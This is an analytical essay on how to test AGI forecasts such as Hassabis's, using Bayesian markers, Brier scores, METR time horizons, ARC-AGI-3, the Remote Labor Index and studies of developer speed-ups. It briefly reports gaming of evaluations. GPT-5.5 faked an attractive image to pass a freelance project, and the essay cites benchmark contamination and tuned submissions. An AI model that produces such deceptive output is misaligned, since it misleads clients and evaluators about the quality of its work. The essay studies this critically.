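A marker that is equally likely whether a forecast is right or wrong is no help in testing it. Rising investment in computing is close to being such a marker, because companies that believe in AGI will spend heavily whether or not they are right. Sarma and colleagues rate it among the most robust signals, but by "robust" they mean consistent and independent, not that it predicts a particular date. A sudden collapse in spending would be much more informative.

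An AI that can remember what it learned last week might fall in the "nearly essential" row. Hassabis's definition requires this ability, so if it is still missing late in 2027, that would count heavily against his window, though its arrival would support the window only modestly. A successful new theory of physics from an AI would be much stronger support, but its absence would count for little, because few people would expect one by 2027 even if AGI were close.

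National productivity figures are a weak marker over two or three years. Firms adopting AI first spend money on building tools, preparing data and reorganising work, and accounting rules treat most of that spending as a current cost rather than an investment. Brookings describes the resulting J-curve, in which measured productivity dips before the gains appear. If a forecaster thinks a visible jump by 2027 has a 30% chance with AGI on its way and a 20% chance without it, the absence of a jump would lower a 30% estimate for AGI only to 27%.

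All these inputs are judgements, and Marcus would presumably give different figures from Hassabis for almost any marker. Two people can therefore agree that a marker has appeared and still change their minds by different amounts. Writing the figures down in advance at least shows where they disagree and stops them from adjusting the figures to suit the result.

Forecasters can easily mistakenly count related markers as separate evidence. If two independent markers like the one in the example both appear, the odds double twice and the estimate rises to 63%. Five would raise it to 93%. But five coding tests that all improve because of the same new training method are closer to one marker than to five. The forecaster has to estimate how likely each additional marker was, given that the earlier ones had appeared. If, after the first coding result, a second was 95% likely with AGI on its way and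 85% likely without it, the second raises the estimate only from 46% to 49%.

### What a missed date shows

Someone who gives AGI a 70% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 also gives it a 30% chance of not arriving, so one miss cannot refute the forecast, but it can be a reason to trust the forecaster less. Suppose I think it equally likely that events she calls 90% likely happen 90% of the time or only half the time. If one such event then doesn't happen, the chance that the 90% figure is right falls from 50% to 17%.

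In 1950, the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a way to score such forecasts. The Brier score is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

Under this rule, a forecaster gets her lowest, and therefore best, expected score by announcing the probability she believes. If she believes 40% but announces 90%, her expected score is 0.49, compared with 0.24 if she announces 40%. Exaggerating raises her expected score by the square of the gap between what she says and what she believes, in this case 0.5², or 0.25. Hassabis cannot receive a score for October's window because he attached no probability to it.

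The score on a single forecast is mostly luck. It takes many forecasts to tell whether someone is well calibrated, meaning that events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and AGI can provide only one. Dated markers provide more, and they can be scored sooner. But Sarma and colleagues warn that good calibration on short-term, precise questions may not carry over to long-term, vague ones, so a forecaster who does well on the markers could still be wrong about AGI.

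### When the date keeps moving

A relative date such as "two to three years" hides delays. To stand by his October 2026 forecast in October 2027, Hassabis would have to say "one to two years". If he says "two to three years" again, the window has moved a year later. Converting each statement to calendar dates and comparing them shows whether the forecast has slipped.

Hassabis has moved his AGI forecast both later and earlier. Kantrowitz (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, quotes him as putting AGI "three to five years away", which meant 2028 to 2030. A year later he said five to ten years, and the window he gave in October is back within the original one.

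Some slippage is reasonable. A forecaster who thinks AGI could arrive at any time should move her estimate back a little as time passes without it. In the extreme case, she might think AGI has a 25% chance of arriving in each year, if it hasn't already. Her median wait is then always about 2.4 years, however long she has waited, so she could honestly say "two to three years" every October. But if she were right, there would be only a 32% chance of four years passing without AGI, and a 10% chance of eight. Repeated slippage should eventually make her doubt the 25%. A forecaster who gives a narrow window, as Hassabis did in October, can justify much less slippage this way.

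### How markers lose their value

Markers lose most of their value if they are chosen after the fact. If ten independent markers each have a 40% chance of appearing even when AGI is far away, the chance that at least one appears is more than 99%, so an enthusiast can nearly always find a success to announce. A sceptic can find a failure almost as easily. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe a similar problem in machine-learning research, where researchers gradually come to claim that they planned an unexpected finding.

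Measures also lose value when developers aim at them, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Sarma and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects introduced in 2020. GPT-3 scored about 43%, and by 2023 GPT-4 reached 86.4%, close to the roughly 90% that human experts score. But researchers found that GPT-4 could guess a missing answer option 57% of the time, so it may have seen the questions in training. In another case, Meta entered a specially tuned model in LM Arena, a public chatbot ranking, and released a substantially different version.

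When companies train for a test, they raise the chance of a high score without AGI, which makes the score weaker evidence. If that chance rises from 40% to 70% in the original example, then by Bayes' rule, seeing the marker raises the estimate from 30% to only 33%. Measures of usefulness and integration have the same weakness, because a firm that rewards its staff for using AI will record more use whether or not the work improves.

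Sarma and colleagues recommend tests with new questions every month and private question sets kept outside the laboratories. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are less hopeful, because they suspect that even Chollet's ARC puzzles, which he designed to resist memorising, have become another leaderboard on which companies compete.

Forecasts can also change what they predict. Moore's law began as an observation about progress in computer chips. The semiconductor industry then planned around it, and firms knew they would fall behind if they did not keep pace. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Forecasts that AGI is near could likewise speed its arrival by attracting money and talent, or delay it by alarming governments into restricting it. Hassabis has admitted to choosing provocative words partly to make governments prepare.

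If governments did limit AI training and AGI then failed to arrive by 2029, the missed forecast would be weak evidence about his technical judgement. A forecaster can deal with this by stating conditions in advance, such as "provided no major government caps the size of training runs", because conditions added after the deadline are just excuses. Sarma and colleagues also point out that laboratories and forecasters share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors. Readers therefore can't treat three chief executives' agreement on a date as three independent pieces of evidence.

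### What a testable claim contains

A testable claim about AGI needs an event, a date, a probability, a judge, and markers with their own due dates. Hassabis's October forecast has an event and a date but lacks the other three.

The hardest part of a testable forecast to supply may be a judge who decides whether AGI has arrived. According to 小兔子斯嘉丽, the October 2025 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI required an independent panel of experts to confirm AGI before OpenAI could stop sharing revenue with Microsoft. Six months later, the companies, which had billions of dollars at stake, replaced the panel's verdict with a fixed end date in 2030, evidently because a date was easier to work with.

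A complete claim might look like this. The numbers are only for illustration.

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Event | One AI system scores at least 95% on the October 2025 test framework from Hendrycks and colleagues, with no area below 80% |
| Date | 31 December 2028 |
| Probability | 30%, provided no major government caps training runs |
| Judge | Three named experts, chosen jointly by a believer and a sceptic, with access to the system |
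| Marker of power, due 31 December 2027 | An AI agent completes eight of ten unseen software projects that each take a skilled person two weeks. Chance of 80% if the forecast is right, 40% if wrong |
| Marker of usefulness, due 31 December 2027 | In a randomised trial, office workers with AI finish a month's normal work in half the time at equal quality. Chance of 60% if the forecast is right, 20% if wrong |

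The example has no marker of integration because firms take years to reorganise, and little would show by the end of 2027. If both markers appear and are independent, the estimate rises from 30% to 72%. That is probably too high, since both depend on AI being reliable over long tasks. If neither appears, the estimate falls to about 7%. If AI completes the software projects but the office workers do not speed up enough, the two results cancel out exactly and the estimate stays at 30%.

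## Evidence on power from tests of AI systems

The best-known measure of power is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person takes to do the task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025, and several forecasts of AGI now use it.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR estimates the length of a task. It hires professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One task is to speed up a tool for trade executions by writing custom code for graphics chips, which takes people about eight hours according to the newsletter Understanding AI. METR takes the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts as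 the task's length. According to a review of its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, an attempt counted as a failure if the person gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran past eight hours. Where METR has no reliable timings, as must often happen with longer tasks, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

METR then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length. Every doubling of length cuts the odds of success by the same factor. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on 16-hour tasks, and its odds double each time the length is halved. Its odds are then 1 to 1 at 16 hours, 2 to 1 at eight hours, and 4 to 1, or 80%, at four hours. Its 50% horizon is therefore 16 hours and its 80% horizon is four hours. The same curve would put its 99%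 horizon at about ten minutes, but METR doesn't report that level because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and agents usually finish them several times faster. An agent's chance of success also varies widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human testers know as little about a project as a new hire would, so an employee familiar with the code might need much less time than they do.

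### How fast the horizon is growing

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds. By early 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached 50 minutes, and METR put the doubling time at about seven months. METR added tasks in January 2026, and its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave a doubling time of 196.5 days over the whole period and 130.8 days since 2023. The technology writer Ramez Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours at 80% success in spring 2026.

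Extending that figure gives a rough idea of what Hassabis's window implies. At the faster rate, a four-hour horizon in April 2026 would grow to about 500 hours, or three months of full-time work, by October 2028 and to about 20 months by October 2029. At the slower rate, the horizon would be two and a half weeks of full-time work in October 2028 and nine weeks a year later.

The two rates would give visibly different results before then. Suppose a forecaster's marker is an AI that completes 80% of unseen two-week software projects by the end of 2027. This requires an 80% horizon of about 80 hours. By that date, the faster rate gives roughly 115 hours and the slower rate roughly 37, so the marker will probably be met only if progress continues at close to its pace since 2023.

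METR can no longer measure the strongest models reliably with this set of tasks. The January update raised the number of long tasks only from 14 to 31, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the enlarged set "nearly saturated". In May, when METR added an early result for Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. If a model fails very few tasks, its curve's position depends heavily on statistical assumptions. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a single mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' horizons less.

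The trend in time horizons is more robust than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data allowing for errors in the human timings. An error as large as the typical difference between testers would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had given harder tasks to stronger testers, which might distort the doubling time.

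However, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models were in this easier range in 2023 and 2024, so the 130.8-day doubling time probably overstates how fast they were improving.

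METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title also describes those capabilities as harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

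### Mathematics, from test questions to open problems

FrontierMath, from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a collection of original mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. When Epoch launched the hardest level, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved before. Epoch declared the tier saturated, as the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Fourteen months is quick even for AI, where leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, according to Sarma and colleagues.

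A near-perfect score can overstate a model's ability if the model saw the questions in training, which is known as contamination, or if the developer reran the test with different prompts, software and computing budgets until it got a score it liked. Live Science reported that two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, suspected such reruns when OpenAI revised several of Astra's published results after the launch. OpenAI had changed one error rate from 4.2% to 2.0% and then back again.

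In mathematics, proofs of open problems largely remove this doubt, because no model can memorise a proof that nobody has found. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about networks. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September. In November, Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof, written in the proof-checking language Lean, from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

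Models can clearly do the kind of mathematics that Tier 4 tests, and much more, but it is less clear what this implies about AGI. A forecaster who in 2025 treated a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a sign that AGI was close was assuming that the proof would require abilities that come only with general intelligence. Yet Astra failed more than half of the business workflows on which OpenAI tested it. A great mathematical result is evidently more likely without AGI than that forecaster assumed, so it is weaker evidence that AGI is close.

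### Why ARC-AGI-3 gave two scores

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the ARC-AGI-3 games are turn-based and come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules, infer the goal and plan a series of moves. To set a human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. An AI scores well only if it learns about as efficiently as those people did. People can solve all the games, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48%.

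OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly on the test. After each move, the standard software discarded the model's private reasoning, so Sol had to work out the game again every turn from a list of past moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI changed the software to keep the reasoning and to summarise old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

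The same difference explains Astra's two scores. It got 62.7% in the standard setup, where it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% with software that kept its reasoning. The second run also cost less, $19,000 instead of $26,000. Keeping the reasoning mattered more than the amount of reasoning. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with its reasoning kept, even at the lowest reasoning setting, which was 34 points above its best standard result.

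Astra's scores in both setups are useful. The standard setup treats every company's model alike, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed under it. The other setup gives a fairer comparison with people, who remember what they were thinking a moment ago when they play. In that setup, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on efficiency even after AI learned to solve the games. The comparison that spread at the launch, between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, is misleading because Sol got its score in the standard setup. With both models in the standard setup, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still remarkable for one model generation.

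ARC Prize does not treat even a 99.9% score as proof of AGI because the games are closed worlds, in which the same move in the same situation always has the same effect and every level has a definite goal. Much ordinary work has neither feature. The foundation is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself.

### Combining tests when single ones saturate

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks on one scale, so that researchers can keep comparing models after individual benchmarks saturate. It estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and an ability for each model. An examiner could similarly compare pupils who sat different exams if some pupils sat both, because their marks would show how much harder one exam was than the other. Epoch can add a harder benchmark as an old one saturates if enough models have taken both.

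Epoch's index offers a partial check on METR's trend. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the recent acceleration, notes that METR's tasks cover only coding, which AI companies focus on, but that progress on Epoch's broader index also became about twice as fast in early 2024. Both measures could still saturate without anyone having built AGI, according to the essay.

Forecasters also use such indices to estimate horizons that METR cannot measure. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on Epoch's index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, similarly used Anthropic's internal index to estimate that the strongest available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. This assumes that the relation between index and horizon still holds at task lengths where METR's January task set could not confirm it.

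Composite scores also depend on which tests go into them. Astra and Sol both scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, despite Astra's large lead on ARC-AGI-3. If every component is easy to grade automatically, averaging them won't reveal weaknesses in other kinds of work. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR gave this as a reason why Anthropic's internal index might exaggerate real progress.

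### Abilities that the tests barely cover

In April, Hassabis still listed continual learning, memory and reasoning as unsolved. Tom's Guide reports that he also wants AI to become more consistent, and his definition of AGI requires scientific originality. The autumn's proofs are strong evidence of reasoning ability, at least in mathematics. Continual learning, memory, consistency and scientific originality have weaker tests or none.

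| Ability | Nearest test | Result | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continual learning | ARC-AGI-3 | Astra: 62.7% or 99.9% | Whether a skill lasts after the game ends |
| Long-term memory | The memory tests in the October 2025 framework from Hendrycks and colleagues | Among GPT-5's worst areas | Models released since then |
| Consistency | METR's 80% horizon | Mythos Preview: four hours | Reliability of 99%, which many jobs need |
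| Original theory | Hassabis's proposed "Einstein test" | No recognised result | Nobody has agreed how to run or judge it |

ARC-AGI-3 showed that software can make up for some missing memory over the length of a game. But a job lasts much longer, and each summary of old material may omit a detail that matters later. According to Live Science, Astra did worse than Sol on Artificial Analysis's test of reasoning across large documents, so progress on memory has been uneven even within a single session.

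A direct test of continual learning would be simple to design. An evaluator could teach a model a company's procedures by correcting its work for a month, then compare it with a fresh copy given only the written manual. If the experienced model did no better, it would have learned nothing from doing the job.

Consistency is easier to measure, but the results depend on what is tested. OpenAI reported that Astra gave false information in 4.2% of cases on an internal test. Artificial Analysis measured how often a model guesses instead of admitting that it doesn't know, counting only questions it cannot answer correctly. Astra guessed on 51% of these, down from 92% for Sol. Both companies found a large improvement, but a worker who guessed half the time when she didn't know the answer would need close supervision.

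Business Standard reports two more Astra scores that bear on consistency: 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks. Both tests require a model to pursue a goal through many steps, and a single mistake can spoil the result.

### Is progress fast only where answers are easy to check?

The largest gains have come in coding, mathematics and closed games, where a computer can check success. One explanation is that reinforcement learning needs a reward for each success. A program can test code and supply that reward millions of times, but it may take years to learn whether a research direction was a good choice. If this explanation is right, AI could keep breaking records in mathematics while remaining mediocre at most work, and Hassabis's date would be too early.

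Like the companies, test designers need tasks that software can mark, so benchmarks over-represent the tidy work that AI does best, Naam argues. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when evaluators judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

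Naam finds an even larger gap inside AI companies. At 80% success, models complete real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusts the OpenAI figure for ambiguous or impossible requests. The task lengths estimated from capability indices are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

A defender of short timelines could argue that this gap would delay progress rather than stop it, since METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at different levels. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would take 1.8 years at the faster of METR's two rates and 2.7 years at the slower. AI performance on real work at OpenAI would then match today's benchmark estimates between the summer of 2028 and the summer of 2029, close to Hassabis's window. But that would be an 80% horizon of only about nine hours, far short of doing a job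 for months.

Naam also disputes that the growth rates are the same. He found that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. Growth looks faster at lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, between March and October, agents' success rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents therefore succeeded more often in October than they had in March on tasks half as long. At a 23% success rate, the horizon more than doubled in seven months, roughly in line with METR's long-run trend, so the difficulty seems to be getting agents to succeed reliably.

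AI is also getting better at tasks that require judgement. A year ago, METR rated the best models "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations. It now rates newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar". Two ratings are little evidence of how fast models are improving, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. AI research includes many checkable tasks, so AI might help find better training methods for tasks that are harder to check.

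The scores do count against one way Hassabis could have been wrong, which is that progress might have stalled by now. Suppose a forecaster gave AGI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2029, and thought continued rapid gains on tests in 2026 were 95% likely if AGI was coming by then and 60% likely if it was not. Seeing those gains should raise her estimate to about 40%. The increase is modest because she would also expect rapid progress on checkable tasks if AGI were ten years away. If the 80% horizon on real, messy work rose from minutes to several days by the end of 2027, she would have reason to raise her estimate much further.

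## Evidence on usefulness from trials of real work

Test scores measure what an AI system can do, but its usefulness also depends on what the work is worth and who has to check it. The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring usefulness than most benchmarks. It gives AI agents projects that people have already completed, mostly for paying clients, and human evaluators judge whether a client would accept the results.

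### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 projects, most of them bought from freelancers on Upwork. The projects include floor plans, animated advertisements, sound effects and data analysis. Each comes with a brief, the necessary files and a professional's finished work. On average, a project took a person 28.9 hours and cost $633, but the medians were 11.5 hours and $200.

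The agent gets the brief and the files and produces its own version, which three evaluators compare with the professional's. Each evaluator decides whether a reasonable client would reject the agent's version, or whether it is acceptable and as good as the professional's, or better. The majority verdict stands, and the score is the percentage of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's, with no partial credit for an almost finished project.

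Evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is easy to reach when almost every project fails. Two people who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the AI's work became more complex.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5% on the index, which the Center for AI Safety built with the data company Scale AI. The center reported in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026. Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, scored 41.3%. Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra third with 20.8%, according to the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). In a little over a year, the best result rose from about 6 projects out of 240 to about 99. Sampling error is roughly six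 percentage points either way, which is too small to explain Fable 5.2's 20-point lead.

Part of the rise came from giving agents more resources. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives the original spending limit as $30 per project. By July the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. Agents also had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised their work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. But Fable 5 scored almost twice as high as Opus 4.8 with a similar setup, so better models must account for a good share of the progress.

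The Center for AI Safety says the score is doubling every three months, which can't last because a percentage can't exceed 100. The odds of success give a more sensible projection. They rose about 27-fold in just over a year, from 1:39 to about 7:10. At the same rate, another 27-fold rise would take the score to 95% around the end of 2027. This projection is probably somewhat generous, since it assumes that working conditions will also keep improving.

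### What a 41% success rate is worth

A client who tries AI first still has to pay a freelancer if it fails. Suppose the AI uses the full $150 on a project that a freelancer would do for $200. With a 41.3% chance of success, the expected cost is $150 plus 58.7% of $200, or $267, which is more than hiring the freelancer at once. On a project at the average price of $633, trying AI first lowers the expected cost to about $521. Most attempts presumably cost less than the $150 limit, but these estimates leave out the client's time.

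Someone also has to check which results are good. The human evaluators took 11 minutes on average, and they had a professional's version to compare against, which a real client wouldn't have. An AI judge would be cheaper, but the one the Center for AI Safety built passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude. Catching this required opening the model in the right software, which AI judges do badly for the same reason AI workers do.

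The index covers only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, work with clients such as tutoring, and work in teams such as project management. They also excluded jobs whose results take a long time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking, and jobs that are hard to inspect in a web browser, such as back-end programming. Every project has a brief with enough information to finish it, because the professional who did the job supplied the brief. The index therefore doesn't test finding out what the client wants, which is often a large part of the work.

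Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its capabilities index. Fable 5.2 can therefore match a professional on two in five freelance projects and still not meet an employer's standard.

The index also limits what we can infer from METR's time horizons, which assume that tasks become harder for AI as they take people longer. On freelance projects, AI's success rate stays flat or rises slightly as projects take people longer. Current models cannot reliably transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, but they can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. A forecast that AI will manage month-long software projects by some date therefore doesn't apply to month-long projects in general.

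### How much faster AI makes programmers

Most people use AI as a helper rather than a replacement, so researchers also measure uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up people's work. METR ran the best-known trial, with 16 experienced open-source developers working on mature projects they knew well. For each of 246 tasks, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. With the tools of early 2025, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, an uplift of 0.84x. Yet the developers believed afterwards that AI had made them 20% faster, which would be an uplift of 1.25x if they meant that it had saved 20% of their time.

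The slowdown result is out of date, since those tools are nearly two years old. The developers' misjudgment is still relevant, because much of the evidence about today's AI comes from asking people how much it helps them. Staff at AI companies report far larger speed-ups in surveys, but those surveys have the same weakness.

METR's later study found a speed-up of between 1.04x and 1.2x. METR thinks this is too low because developers who expected AI to help them a lot were less likely to take part. Joining meant giving up AI on some tasks, so developers who gained more from AI had more to lose. If AI made half of all developers twice as fast and the other half 10% faster, the average speed-up would be 1.55x. If four fifths of the first group then refused to join, the average among the remaining developers would be only 1.25x. Developers who join can cause the same bias by not submitting tasks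 they would hate to do without AI.

This bias should grow as AI improves, so a trial of the same design could show a small speed-up in 2027 even if AI had become far more useful. A firm could avoid much of the problem by choosing at random which teams get a new system first. Nobody would have to give up their existing tools, but the trial would measure only what the new system added to those tools.

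### A company that doubled its output of code

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. Output was measured in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the company accepts. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the earlier rate.

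It is less certain how much of this increase AI caused. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI with that of colleagues in the same month. Their main estimate was 1.46x. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, gave about 1.14x and 1.18x, and neither result was statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use, because they treat the company-wide surge of early 2026 as a general change over time rather than an effect of AI.

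The gain seemed to grow with use. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and had roughly doubled after nine months. A trial that covers only a few tasks per developer would miss most of such a gain. AI adoption also raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, where the effect could have been chance. The developers in METR's early 2025 trial worked on old, mature projects, which may partly explain why AI did not help them.

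The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that people weren't gaming the public target in the simplest way, by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours account for at most a fifth of the gain. But the company spent more than ten times as much on its main AI tool per pull request in April 2026 as in July 2025.

The extra code also doubled each reviewer's load, because the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewers took on more of the work, and by the end they covered about 84% of pull requests.

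The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which He and colleagues count as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is only weak evidence against slower damage, because a reversal happens only if somebody notices a fault and undoes the whole change, and fewer people were now reading the code. He and colleagues also say that none of their checks measures what the added code accomplished.

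Other organisations show a similar but less uniform pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations and finds less human review as signs of automation increase. In the typical period, people reviewed AI-assisted changes 8 percentage points less often than other changes. The gap disappears when weighted by contributor, so a minority of very active people probably causes it. Among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

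### Why faster coding is not enough

The study by He and colleagues counted changes to code, not products released to customers. After a change is accepted, people still have to decide what to build, make the parts work together, test the product and choose when to release it. The strain on reviewers at the company in the study suggests that these human steps limit the pace once code is easy to produce. Some of the added code may also have been less valuable.

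Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, speeding up one stage of a job can cut the total time by no more than that stage's share of it. Suppose, for illustration, that coding takes 40% of the work behind a release and everything else takes 60%. If coding becomes three times as fast, the whole job takes 0.60 + 0.40 ÷ 3, or about 73% of the original time, a speed-up of less than 1.4x. Even if coding took no time at all, the speed-up would be only 1.67x. Faster coding alone will therefore soon stop adding much, but a system that could also review, test and plan would remove this limit.

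That distinction matters for AGI because Hassabis's definition requires the second kind of system. An increase in coding activity, however large, is therefore weak evidence for his forecast. An increase in finished products would be better evidence, though still imperfect, because companies can release more software that nobody wants.

### What each method can show

Random assignment is the best way to find out whether AI caused a change, because chance alone decides who uses it. But trials are usually small and short, and they often test isolated tasks. In controlled experiments cited by He and colleagues, developers finished such tasks 21% to 56% faster with AI, a much better result than in METR's early trial. Speed-ups on neatly defined exercises may not carry over to large projects with years of history.

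Workplace records cover real jobs for months or years, and can show how AI affects reviewers as well as the people using it. Their weakness is that workers choose when to use AI. A study of 16,223 Microsoft engineers found about 40% more pull requests in an engineer's weeks of heaviest AI use. But engineers may use AI most in weeks when they have the most code to write. If so, some of the extra output would have happened without it.

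Asking people is quick and can reveal things that no log records, such as ideas waiting to be tested, but it is much less reliable for measuring speed. Self-reports are most useful when people give the same kind of answer repeatedly, because a steady bias would distort the level but not the trend. The trend would be distorted too if enthusiasm for AI grew as AI improved.

All three methods are hard to apply to work that nobody would have attempted without AI. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the models helped its engineers complete "otherwise-infeasible software migrations". If that is right, there is no meaningful completion time without AI to compare with, and a trial limited to ordinary tasks would miss the benefit. But Anthropic sells these models, so evidence from customers would be worth more.

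### What to look for by the end of 2027

Three results would help show whether AGI will arrive by October 2029, the end of Hassabis's window. The table again starts from a 30% chance, and its other probabilities are only illustrative.

| Result by 31 December 2027 | Chance if AGI comes by October 2029 | Chance if it does not | Estimate if it appears | Estimate if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
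| An AI scores at least 90% on the Remote Labor Index | 85% | 50% | 42% | 11% |
| AI doubles software releases per developer, with no loss of quality | 50% | 15% | 59% | 20% |
| AI completes most of a sample of three-month contracts alone, including dealing with the client | 40% | 5% | 77% | 21% |

A score of 90% on the index would be only moderate evidence for AGI by 2028 or 2029, because the present trend would produce it anyway and the projects are self-contained commissions, which suit AI best. Failure to reach 90% would be stronger evidence against the forecast. A best score still below 60% would make the forecast very doubtful, because a system with every human cognitive ability should find these projects easy and would be due in less than two years. A forecaster who thought such a low score 3% likely if AGI were on its way and 20% likely if it were not would lower her probability of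 AGI by 2028 or 2029 from 30% to 6%.

If releases per developer had hardly risen by then, that would be weaker evidence against Hassabis's forecast than a low index score, because companies might be slow to reorganise. But an AI that could do the reviewing and testing should start to speed up releases, at least in small firms that can change quickly.

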